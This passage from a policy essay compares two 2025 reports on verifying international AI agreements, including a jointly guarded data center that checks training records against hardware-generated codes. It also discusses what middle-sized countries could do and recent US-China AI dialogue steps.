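Two reports from 2025 propose verification that depends less on spying. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to verify rules on projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Three involve equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that copy the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The report lists several drawbacks of national intelligence, including that it is "harder for third parties to verify." It treats satellite images only as a supplement.

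The other report comes from a team led by researchers at Oxford. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, consider spying and satellites "of limited use" for learning what a rival's computers are doing. They propose a data center that the parties would build and guard together. It would work roughly like this:

1. While a company's computers train a model, trusted hardware turns records of the program and data into short codes. The codes reveal nothing about the records, but altered records would not match them.
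2. The company later sends the actual records, encrypted, to the shared data center.
3. Computers there confirm that the records match the codes, then run tests on them. A test might count the operations in a training run.
4. The other side learns the results but never sees the records.

To trust the results, each side would have to inspect the hardware in both places and monitor it continuously. The parties could use security features that some AI chips already have, or put new devices in the network equipment.

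A state without an intelligence service could use a system like this if it had the right to take part. It would need engineers who could examine the hardware and write tests, and Brazil, Canada and Singapore all have them. Seismologists gave smaller countries a similar role in verifying the test ban. Poorer countries could share a team. But if only Americans and Chinese could inspect the shared data center, everyone else would have to trust them that it worked.

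The method isn't limited to two countries, and Harack and colleagues mention that a larger group of competent parties could check one another. But each additional government with access to the hardware might tamper with it or steal secrets.

The method also covers only the computers that inspectors know about, so Harack and colleagues still want states to use satellites and intelligence to catch false or incomplete declarations. Middle-sized countries would again depend on others to find hidden sites, but they could check for themselves whether the declared ones were following the rules, which would be a considerable improvement on Article X.

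The Oxford report differs from the MIRI draft mainly in who receives the results, and negotiators could change that without any new technology. Both provide for security features in chips, power measurements and cameras, and Scher co-wrote the Oxford report.

Harack and colleagues think governments could deploy some verification devices outside the chips after several months of focused work, but that a full system would take a few years. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the equipment until researchers make much more progress, while whistleblower programs and interviews need less preparation. An agreement signed soon would therefore rely heavily on human sources and national intelligence, which produce the evidence that is hardest to show to other countries.

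### The first talks between Washington and Beijing

Scher and colleagues imagine their agreement developing in stages. The American and Chinese leaders would start with a joint declaration on responsible AI. Their officials would then set up secure communication channels, and once a year the two governments would secretly tell each other the location and capacity of their data centers.

The two governments have since taken some steps of this kind. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree*). The White House called the subject "super intelligence" and the Chinese State Council called it "AI," but both described the purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits, according to the statements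 quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In Shenzhen in November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, but neither government explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen (2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

These arrangements are all bilateral, and they are a long way from setting limits that anyone would need to verify. Under the plan, other countries would join later, using reporting forms based on the ones the two powers had already worked out. Countries that want a share of the data would do better to ask before those forms exist.
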